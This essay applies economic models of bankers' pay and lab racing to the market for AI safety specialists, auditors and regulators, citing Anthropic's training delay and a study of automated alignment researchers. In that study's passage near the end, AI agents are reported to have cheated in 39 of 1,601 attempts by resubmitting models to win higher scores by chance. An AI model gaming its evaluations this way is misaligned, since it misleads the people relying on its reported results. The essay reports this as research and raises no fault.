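Some risks become apparent only after the person who took them has changed jobs. *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2015) studies bank managers who don't yet know how talented they are. A safe project pays the same whoever runs it, while a risky one pays more under a talented manager and less under anyone else. An employer learns for certain whether a manager is talented only if the manager stays until the project ends.

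In an example with invented figures, half of all managers are talented. The risky project earns $1 million with a talented manager and nothing with an untalented one, while the safe project earns $100,000. Employers compete for managers, so each manager's later pay equals what employers expect them to produce.

A manager who stays earns $550,000 on average, with an equal chance of $1 million or, after moving to safe projects, $100,000. A manager who leaves before the result is known still looks average to the next employer, who expects $500,000 from the risky project and pays that amount. Leaving costs the manager $50,000 on average but removes the gamble, so a manager who dislikes risk may well prefer it. The $50,000 is a real loss, because unsuitable people keep running risky projects.

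If nobody could change jobs, the employer could pay every manager $550,000 and assign each to the right project. Competition prevents this because once a manager proved talented, a rival would offer $1 million, and no money would be left to support the others.

A cost of switching jobs makes people more likely to stay. If the manager in the example values the gamble the same as a guaranteed $430,000, any switching cost above $70,000 is enough to keep them from leaving. AI researchers in California face a lower barrier to switching than most, because courts there refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses. In the 2012 version of the paper, Acharya and colleagues also show that a well-chosen salary cap, or a large tax on people who change employers, would remove the incentive to leave early, though they admit the tax might be hard to implement.

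The economic model assumes that leaving a firm hides a person's part in a project, which is doubtful for AI. In the 2012 version, a bank sells off a project when its manager leaves, so nobody learns how it would have turned out. But an AI developer keeps using a system after one of the hundreds of people who built it resigns, and if the system later fails, former colleagues may remember who skipped which check. AI releases also follow one another within months, which may expose ordinary faults faster than a bank discovers a bad loan. The economic model better fits dangers that emerge slowly, such as a training flaw that becomes serious only in a much more capable successor.

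Acharya and colleagues predict that financial firms whose managers and traders change jobs more often will take more risk. Comparing AI developers in the same way would be useful, but there are too few of them to show much more than a pattern.

### Bids that weaken a rival

A losing bid for staff can make the winning bank riskier. *The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay* (Thanassoulis, 2012) models banks that compete for staff and can go bankrupt. Suppose a bank could hire a trading team for $30 million, but a competitor bids $50 million. If the first bank matches that bid, it has $20 million less to absorb losses. The competitor has spent nothing and has no reason to consider the damage.

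Banks in this model prefer bonuses to fixed pay because a bonus shrinks in a bad year. Thanassoulis recommends limiting the share of its balance sheet that a bank can use for bonuses, which would hold down what every bank can bid. A strict cap on individual bonuses would do harm because banks would replace bonuses with salaries, which they owe even when they are losing money.

This danger arises only when the pay bill is large compared with the losses the employer can survive. High pay for researchers is unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic, which is valued at about $1.3 trillion and pays them largely in shares. Bankruptcy is also not the main danger from an AI developer. A rival's bid is more likely to do harm by leaving less money for safety, the trade-off that Anthropic described in its draft prospectus.

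### Countries that compete for managers

Governments compete for skilled people too. Gietl and Haufler (2018), in *Bonus Taxes and International Competition for Bank Managers*, consider bonus taxes in countries that bankers can move between. Banks pay bonuses that encourage too much risk, partly because they expect taxpayers to rescue them. Each government weighs the tax it collects from a banker against what the banker's risks may cost its taxpayers.

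Suppose a banker pays $100,000 a year in tax. If the expected cost of rescues is $60,000, the country gains by attracting the banker, so governments undercut each other's taxes. If the expected cost is $140,000, each government wants the banker to work elsewhere and raises its tax, which produces a race to the top.

The race to the top depends on the host country bearing the losses from a failure, but an AI accident could hurt people anywhere. Suppose a researcher pays $100,000 a year in tax and adds $300,000 a year in expected harm worldwide, of which the host country bears a fifth. The host gains a net $40,000 a year by attracting the researcher, while other countries lose $240,000. Competition between countries is therefore more likely to weaken rules on AI than rules on bankers' pay, unless governments agree on a common standard.

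### The EU's cap on bankers' bonuses

The EU has tried one of the remedies in these models. Since 2014 it has limited a senior banker's bonus to the size of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders approve. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) examined what happened to executive directors and their banks under this limit.

More executives left after the cap took effect, but the increase came mainly from chief executives of poorly performing banks. A bank may be glad to lose such executives, so the departures are weak evidence that the cap drove away talent. Banks also raised fixed pay to make up for the smaller bonuses. For example, an executive who had earned €1 million in salary and €2 million in bonus could earn the same total with €1.5 million of each. In a bad year the bank would then owe €1.5 million instead of €1 million, which is the problem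 Thanassoulis expected.

Colonnello and colleagues found no reduction in risk-taking by the banks, though they call this evidence only suggestive. Under the multitask model, risk-taking should have fallen somewhat, since salaries had replaced part of the bonus. Perhaps a bonus as large as a salary is still a strong incentive, or executives cared more about the shares they held. Regulators were also changing other rules in the same years, which makes it hard to isolate the cap's effect.

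An AI law that limited bonuses for fast releases might have a similar result. Developers could raise salaries or share awards to keep the same people at the same total cost, and staff with valuable shares would still gain from an early release. Departures might follow a different pattern, because researchers wanted by several laboratories have better alternatives than the chief executive of a struggling bank.

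### A rule for one employer or for all

A worker's outside option is the best job they could take instead of their current one. Bidding among employers improves this option, and a rule that covers only some employers can too.

With rewards of 1.2 for capability and 0.6 for safety, the earlier minimum of 0.4 units of safety effort reduces the job's value to the worker from $720,000 to $660,000 a year, after subtracting the personal burden of effort. If the law covers only one company, its staff can gain $60,000 a year by joining a rival, so the company has to add that much to each salary. For 500 researchers, this comes to $30 million a year, more than the earlier hypothetical cost of 40 compliance staff and an audit.

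If the law covers every employer these workers might join, the rival's job is also worth $660,000. Nobody gains by moving, so the company doesn't have to raise salaries. The staff are worse off because they like their work less. A worker who values careful testing would lose less, or nothing.

Real rules fall between these cases. The state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a young laboratory below that line can offer researchers a job with fewer checks. Location matters less, because a competitor in Texas that sells to Californians probably still has to follow California's law.

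Employers in a neighbouring industry can also weaken a rule. Bénabou and Tirole quote Desai's account of how investment banks lost their best people to hedge funds and private equity firms, which paid more. The banks responded by moving into riskier trading with their own money. Such trading grew from below 20 percent of revenue at major investment banks in 1998 to 45 percent in 2006. A law that covered AI laboratories but not, say, trading firms that train their own models could be weakened in a similar way.

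### A race between laboratories

A rule that binds all employers equalizes the jobs they offer, but it may not reduce what each company gains by getting ahead. Gan (2026) models that gain in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers computing power but not staff, so it can't show what researchers would do, but it is the closest available treatment of how competing AI laboratories might respond to a safety requirement.

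In the model, three laboratories each divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so going slower usually lowers the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of all three companies.

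Each laboratory compares the benefit of one more month of delay with its cost. In the formula, N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least:

N·r + κ(N − 1)π = (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5) ≈ 8.3%

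The same delay would be worthwhile for a cut of 0.25 percent under a common rule designed to maximize the laboratories' joint value. The difference arises because a laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because it can win the prize from its rivals, whereas one of the three still wins if they all slow down together.

Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a common limit on research, they would take 69 months to finish and the chance would be about 6 percent. These are scenario results, not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the limit reduces it to about 4 percent.

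Gan then requires every laboratory to spend more on safety while leaving it free to choose its speed:

| Required share of computing power for safety | Share that racing laboratories spend on capability | Risk of catastrophe when they race | Risk under a common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The requirement lowers risk, but the laboratories offset part of the benefit by racing faster. Gan measures this offset most clearly in a related test that makes safety research 25 percent more productive. If the laboratories kept the same speed, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent, which erases about a quarter of the improvement.

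When the law requires more safety work, the worker in the multitask example does less capability work, because safety work uses some of the worker's limited energy. Gan's laboratories, by contrast, speed up because extra safety makes each month of haste less dangerous, and they can take computing power from customers to do it. At the 25 percent requirement they stop serving customers altogether, since customer revenue has no value in the model. A real company needs that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how far a laboratory would go.

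The size of the prize may help explain why companies bid so much for researchers. Using Gan's figures, a month's lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize were $1 trillion, a researcher who helped a laboratory finish one day sooner would be worth about $550 million to it. Gan doesn't make this calculation, and few individuals could save a whole day. Nearly all the gain would come from lowering the other laboratories' chances, and it would disappear if all the laboratories had to finish at the same time. A binding limit on speed might therefore reduce bidding for capability researchers, whereas a requirement to do more safety work would leave most of the incentive to bid.

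Gan also tests what happens if one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule. Its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three laboratories. But when the prize is small compared with what the companies are worth without it, a small cut by one laboratory makes the others speed up.

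Restraint by a single company has more effect in a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described by UChicago Harris (2026). They find that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to a safer course, and that each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies join the race. In both models, a company may reasonably ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down much on its own.

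### Anthropic's decision to delay

Anthropic has taken roughly that position. The company said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July 2026, 1,171 people who work at these laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

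In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Limiting the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry, some of which is legally difficult without government support.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if safety had not progressed enough by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping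 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has also moved staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2 percent of its staff, though they include some senior technical leaders. If they stay, reassigning them increases safety effort without anyone having to measure that effort or outbid other firms for researchers.

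When a delay binds only one employer, an engineer who joined to train the largest models could leave for a laboratory that is training one now. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That would give such an engineer less to gain by moving.

No reported resignation or change in recruitment has yet been linked to the delay, but five days is too soon to expect one. Later figures will be hard to interpret because Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, which gave many employees new wealth and a reason to reconsider their jobs. Its hiring was also changing already. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company tripled in size in a year, while junior recruits fell from 27 to 9 percent of its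 technical hires since early 2025 as AI took over more of their work. A useful test would be to count how many people leave for other frontier developers, both among those reassigned to safety projects and among those who stayed on the teams they left.

Older figures give a rough baseline. In August 2025 Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to data from the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Mint. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

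Anthropic kept its staff that summer even though it refused to match Meta's largest offers. Amodei said matching them would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. This suggests a company can sometimes keep its researchers without outbidding rivals. But Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain only part of why they stayed, because the company was also growing fast and its models were popular with engineers.

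Employees had no obvious financial reason to resent the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so staff holding shares saw no immediate loss, unlike the employee in the earlier equity example. TechTrenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the news.

The delay is a weak test of commitment, because nobody outside the company can confirm when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to TechTrenches. The delay is believable because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, but rivals still have little evidence to use in deciding whether to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,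 had asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in Fortune (2026) after Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace.

Amodei thinks competition for staff can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the multitask example, this corresponds to a rival bidding for staff by raising the reward for safety, which leads them to put more effort into safety.

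The banking models mostly leave out this possibility, since their workers don't choose an employer for its conduct. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. Rivals could also copy only the practices that candidates can see. A law that made developers publish comparable evidence about their safety work would help candidates see which firms do more than that, and would make it harder for firms to fake a bid based on safety.

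## What happens when safety specialists are scarce

Competition for recruits can spread a good safety practice from one company to another, but each company still needs people who can carry it out. When a law requires more safety work, all the developers it covers look for these people at the same time. If few are available, the law may mostly raise their pay.

### Higher pay or more staff

How much pay rises depends largely on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when their pay rises by one percent. Suppose a new rule makes employers want 30 percent more safety specialists at current pay, and that each one percent rise in pay makes them want 0.5 percent fewer. If w is the percentage rise in pay and s is the supply elasticity, pay settles where the extra demand equals the extra supply:

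30 − 0.5w = s·w, so w = 30/(s + 0.5)

With a supply elasticity of 0.2, pay rises about 43 percent and the number of specialists about 9 percent. With an elasticity of 2, pay rises 12 percent and the number of specialists 24 percent. These figures are approximate because the changes are large, but an exact calculation gives similar results (45 and 8 percent in the first case, 11 and 23 percent in the second).

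In a pool of 1,000 specialists who earn $400,000 each, employers' pay bills rise by about $220 million a year with the low elasticity. About $171 million of that goes to raises for the existing 1,000. Employers gain 86 people, at a total cost of about $2.6 million per added person. With the high elasticity, pay bills rise by $155 million a year and employers gain 240 people, at about $650,000 per added person.

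Employers in this example can hire fewer people when pay rises. If a law instead required employers to fill a fixed number of posts, pay would have to more than double at the low elasticity to attract 30 percent more specialists.

A large employer can also push up pay by hiring. Lehr (2026) estimates in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* that American firms have to pay more to attract more inventors, and that larger employers have more power to hold pay down by hiring fewer. Suppose a laboratory pays 50 specialists $400,000 each and must offer $420,000 to recruit five more. If it gives everyone the same raise, the recruits cost it $3.1 million a year, or $620,000 each. It may leave the posts empty even though it would hire five people if each cost only $420,000. A rule that made it fill the posts would increase safety work as well as pay.

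### Government research spending and scientists' pay

US government research spending has had a similar effect on pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared that spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a regular US household survey. Most research money pays salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so Goolsbee expected much of any increase in spending to go to higher pay.

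Federal research spending grew by 11 percent as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up. According to the economist Romer, Goolsbee's estimates, based on data from 1968 to 1994, suggest that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, who often worked on defence, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who mostly didn't. A general rise in engineers' pay would not produce that pattern.

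Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. At the upper end, a programme credited with 150 new projects would have produced 100. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so some of them did less research.

Later evidence is more encouraging. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, reports that Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that 10 percent more public spending on defence research led to 4.3 percent more private research spending. According to their abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, private companies employed more researchers rather than only paying them more. The two studies are partly compatible, because Moretti and colleagues looked at particular industries and firms, which can hire researchers from others even when the country's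 total supply of scientists barely changes.

Both studies concern government money, whereas companies pay to comply with a safety rule themselves. The supply of AI safety staff may also respond faster than the supply of physicists, because a developer can reassign engineers who already understand its models. Anthropic is doing this now, though the people it moves have to stop doing other work.

Safety researchers also use far more equipment than university researchers did in the 1990s, when equipment made up 5 to 7 percent of university research spending, according to Romer. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, gives each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS 2026). A company under a new rule could therefore get more safety work done without hiring, by giving its current safety staff more computing power.

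Immigration affects the supply of both scientists and AI safety specialists. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of foreign citizens earning American doctorates in science and engineering doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number of Americans earning them rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000. Romer took this as evidence that foreign students responded to demand much more strongly than Americans did. The recent American visa restrictions probably make the supply of safety specialists less responsive to demand too.

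### How many specialists there are

Estimates of the number of safety specialists differ mainly because people disagree about who counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in a 2022 estimate. These figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One reader noted that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, which suggested that the current total was too low by 50 to 100 percent.

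That count gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. A March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gives a much higher figure and contrasts the investment in safety roles with the far larger sums spent on making systems more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the numbers as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, with about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

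OpenAI has 15 safety staff by one count and 200 by another. The lower count probably leaves out people who work on misuse filters and product safeguards, and Mentat notes that the higher one isn't based on a clear definition. A law that requires companies to test for weapons risks calls for different specialists from one that requires research into deceptive models, so neither count shows how many people could do the work a particular law requires.

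The number of technical staff has grown by about 21 percent a year, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. At that rate, it would grow by 30 percent in about 16 months. Laboratories could therefore meet a rule announced two years ahead by hiring new entrants, unless their other demand for these staff grew just as fast.

Many people want to enter the field. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for its summer 2026 intake, an acceptance rate of 5.7 percent. In technical governance, the track closest to a regulator's work, 373 people applied and 20 received offers. MATS now runs three intakes a year. If each has 120 fellows and three-quarters stay in the field, the share MATS reports for everyone who finished before 2026, MATS would supply 270 people a year.

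Many fellows will not be available quickly. The autumn fellowship lasts ten weeks, but more than 80 percent of fellows receive a 6- to 12-month extension. Each intake of 120 fellows also needs about 100 mentors, many of whom come from the laboratories and research groups that are short of staff. Expanding the programme therefore takes up some of the time of the specialists it is meant to supplement.

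### Who loses staff

When pay rises, employers outside the rule lose people to those inside it. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 specialists in the earlier example work at frontier developers and 400 work elsewhere, at evaluators, regulators, universities and small companies. The rule increases demand only at the developers, but everyone has to pay the new rate:

| | Supply elasticity 0.2 | Supply elasticity 2 |
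|---|---|---|
| Rise in pay | 43% | 12% |
| Change at frontier developers | +171 | +264 |
| Change at other employers | −86 | −24 |
| Change in total | +86 | +240 |

With the low elasticity, about half of the developers' new specialists come from the other employers, which lose about 21 percent of their staff. Some of those people would have been checking the developers' work from outside. A rule meant to improve safety inside the companies can therefore weaken independent testing and the regulator that enforces the rule.

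The example assumes that every employer can raise pay when market pay rises. A public body with a fixed salary scale can't, so it would lose more people than the table shows. There seem to be no published figures on how many safety specialists move between laboratories, evaluators and governments each year, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If a developer mainly reassigns its own engineers, as Anthropic did, it takes most of the staff from its capability teams and few from outside bodies.

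### Regulators and independent evaluators

The bodies that check frontier developers are small. These are the estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which are rough and cover only staff who work on safety or governance:

| Body | What it is | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests models | 75 (50 technical) |
| EU AI Office | Regulator for general-purpose models under the AI Act | 50 |
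| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body that works on standards and tests | 10 |
| METR | Nonprofit that measures what models can do | 31 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator that studies deception by models | 19 |
| Transluce | Nonprofit that builds tools for examining models | 15 |

METR had 35 staff by August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people. The top salary exceeds Anthropic's advertised base pay for senior engineers, but METR has no valuable shares to offer.

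Governments are at a greater disadvantage, since they can't offer shares either and most of their salaries follow civil service scales. They could afford to pay more, since paying METR's top salary to all 135 people in the table's three public bodies would cost about $68 million a year. But if supply is inelastic, higher public salaries would mostly take specialists from evaluators and universities. Governments could avoid the salary scales by buying evaluations from outside organizations, though they would then compete with developers for the same few evaluators.

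The shortage of specialists that Barnes describes also affects how much a rule burdens companies. If too few people can test new models in time, a testing requirement that looks minor on paper could delay a release by months.

### The 31 December deadline

The six companies that signed the White House accord will soon test whether there are enough safety specialists to meet demand. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that each has agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. They are also to publish a timetable for technical controls by then, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

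The White House published these dates on 3 December, four weeks before the first of them. Almost nobody can train as an auditor in that time (a MATS fellowship takes ten weeks), so the six companies have to share the existing auditors. METR, Apollo and Transluce together have about 70 staff, which is fewer than 12 for each company even if all three organisations dropped their other work. If each company also recruited ten outsiders for its internal team, the six would need 60 people, nearly twice as many as METR employs.

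Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills needed for a strong system of independent checks. One such system, proposed in Massachusetts, would let auditors examine models before release and question the companies. Training auditors may take longer than many people realize. Funding is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), asks who will pay the evaluators and what their business model will be.

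The companies can still easily meet the deadline, because they have promised to hire an auditor but, as Stan notes, have set no date for finishing an audit. National Law Review points out that the accord also leaves testing methods and standards of independence open. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with a general consulting firm on 30 December. Loose standards make it seem that the supply of auditors can easily grow to meet demand, but only because they let in people who may not be able to spot a dangerous model.

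Strict standards would do the reverse. Many people with the expertise that Illinois requires of auditors gained it at a frontier developer. They may still own shares in that company, which would conflict with the state's independence rule, so few candidates may be left. The state's audit requirement starts in 2028, which gives auditors about a year longer to recruit and train than the accord does.

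How much an auditor can achieve also depends on access. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work as "embedded assessors". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

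Limits on access waste assessors' scarce time. If an assessor needs a week to find out what an engineer could have explained in an hour, the same number of assessors will check far less. Employees may also be afraid to help. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Better access would immediately increase the amount of auditing without new recruits.

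### The burden on smaller companies

A rule that requires companies to employ safety specialists, like other fixed compliance costs, burdens small companies most, and a shortage of specialists adds to the burden. Ten specialists at $400,000 each cost $4 million a year, or 4 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales. If the rule also raised pay by 43 percent, the cost would be $5.7 million, or 5.7 percent of revenue.

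The three American state laws avoid the worst of this because they require companies to do certain tasks rather than employ a set number of specialists, and because their revenue threshold exempts small developers from most duties. For a company just above the threshold, those ten specialists would cost about 1.1 percent of revenue at the higher rate of pay.

A threshold also benefits the companies above it, because exempt companies don't compete with them for specialists. If covering smaller developers increased demand by 40 percent instead of 30, pay would rise by 57 percent instead of 43 at the low elasticity.

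But the law would also raise salaries at firms it exempts. An exempt startup with five safety specialists would have to spend about $860,000 more a year to keep them at the new rate. If it couldn't afford that, it would lose some of them to a larger rival, and its models might become less safe.

The laws are based on the previous year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million has to take on all the large-developer duties soon afterwards, when it is probably also trying to hire in every other department. Phasing the duties in over two years would give it time to train people. Small developers could also share an outside evaluator, since few release enough models to keep a whole team busy all year. The EU's basic duties give small providers less relief.

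### Whether AI can do the work

AI may increase the supply of safety work much faster than training more specialists could. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and a separate program scored the result. The agent then read the other agents' results and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

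For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the hardware used for training. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

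The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans couldn't. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also acknowledge that researchers at frontier laboratories might have had better ideas than the people they recruited. But agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on this kind of problem.

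The method also worked on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

All of this depended on a reliable score. Someone had to know that a fault existed and build a test for it, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults have no such test. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment slow. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A person still has to design the tests and watch for cheating.

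AI is weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They kept 92 pairs in which one proposal clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and the paper's estimate of 77 percent for another human researcher. The gap may close soon, because with so few pairs each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and Fable 5 reached 69 percent when the two proposals addressed different research questions.

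A larger comparison supports the same conclusion, though it covers AI research in general. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of several research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. The agents often found the right direction but were worse at turning it into a concrete approach. In blind reviews, experts rated the proposals below the human papers, and the gap was largest for chance of success.

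AI can help a specialist finish more projects even if it can't replace their judgement. Suppose a safety project takes 10 hours of judgement and 90 hours of experiments, and a specialist works 1,900 hours a year. Without AI, they finish 19 projects. If AI cuts the experiments to 9 hours of their time, they finish 100. If they also need 30 hours to check the AI's work, they finish about 39, twice as many as without AI. For rules that require well-understood tests, this could do more to relieve the shortage than any likely growth in the number of specialists.

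AI models would help less with independent audits. The strongest models belong to the companies being audited, so an auditor that used Claude to examine Anthropic would be relying on the product it was checking. The auditor could use a rival's model instead, but Anthropic would have to give that model access to its secrets.

Automation could also make experienced people scarcer. Researchers usually learn to judge projects by running experiments for someone else, which is the work AI does best. Juniors already make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's hires than they did in early 2025. If other developers do the same, pay for people who can judge safety research may keep rising while new entrants struggle to find jobs that would teach them this skill.
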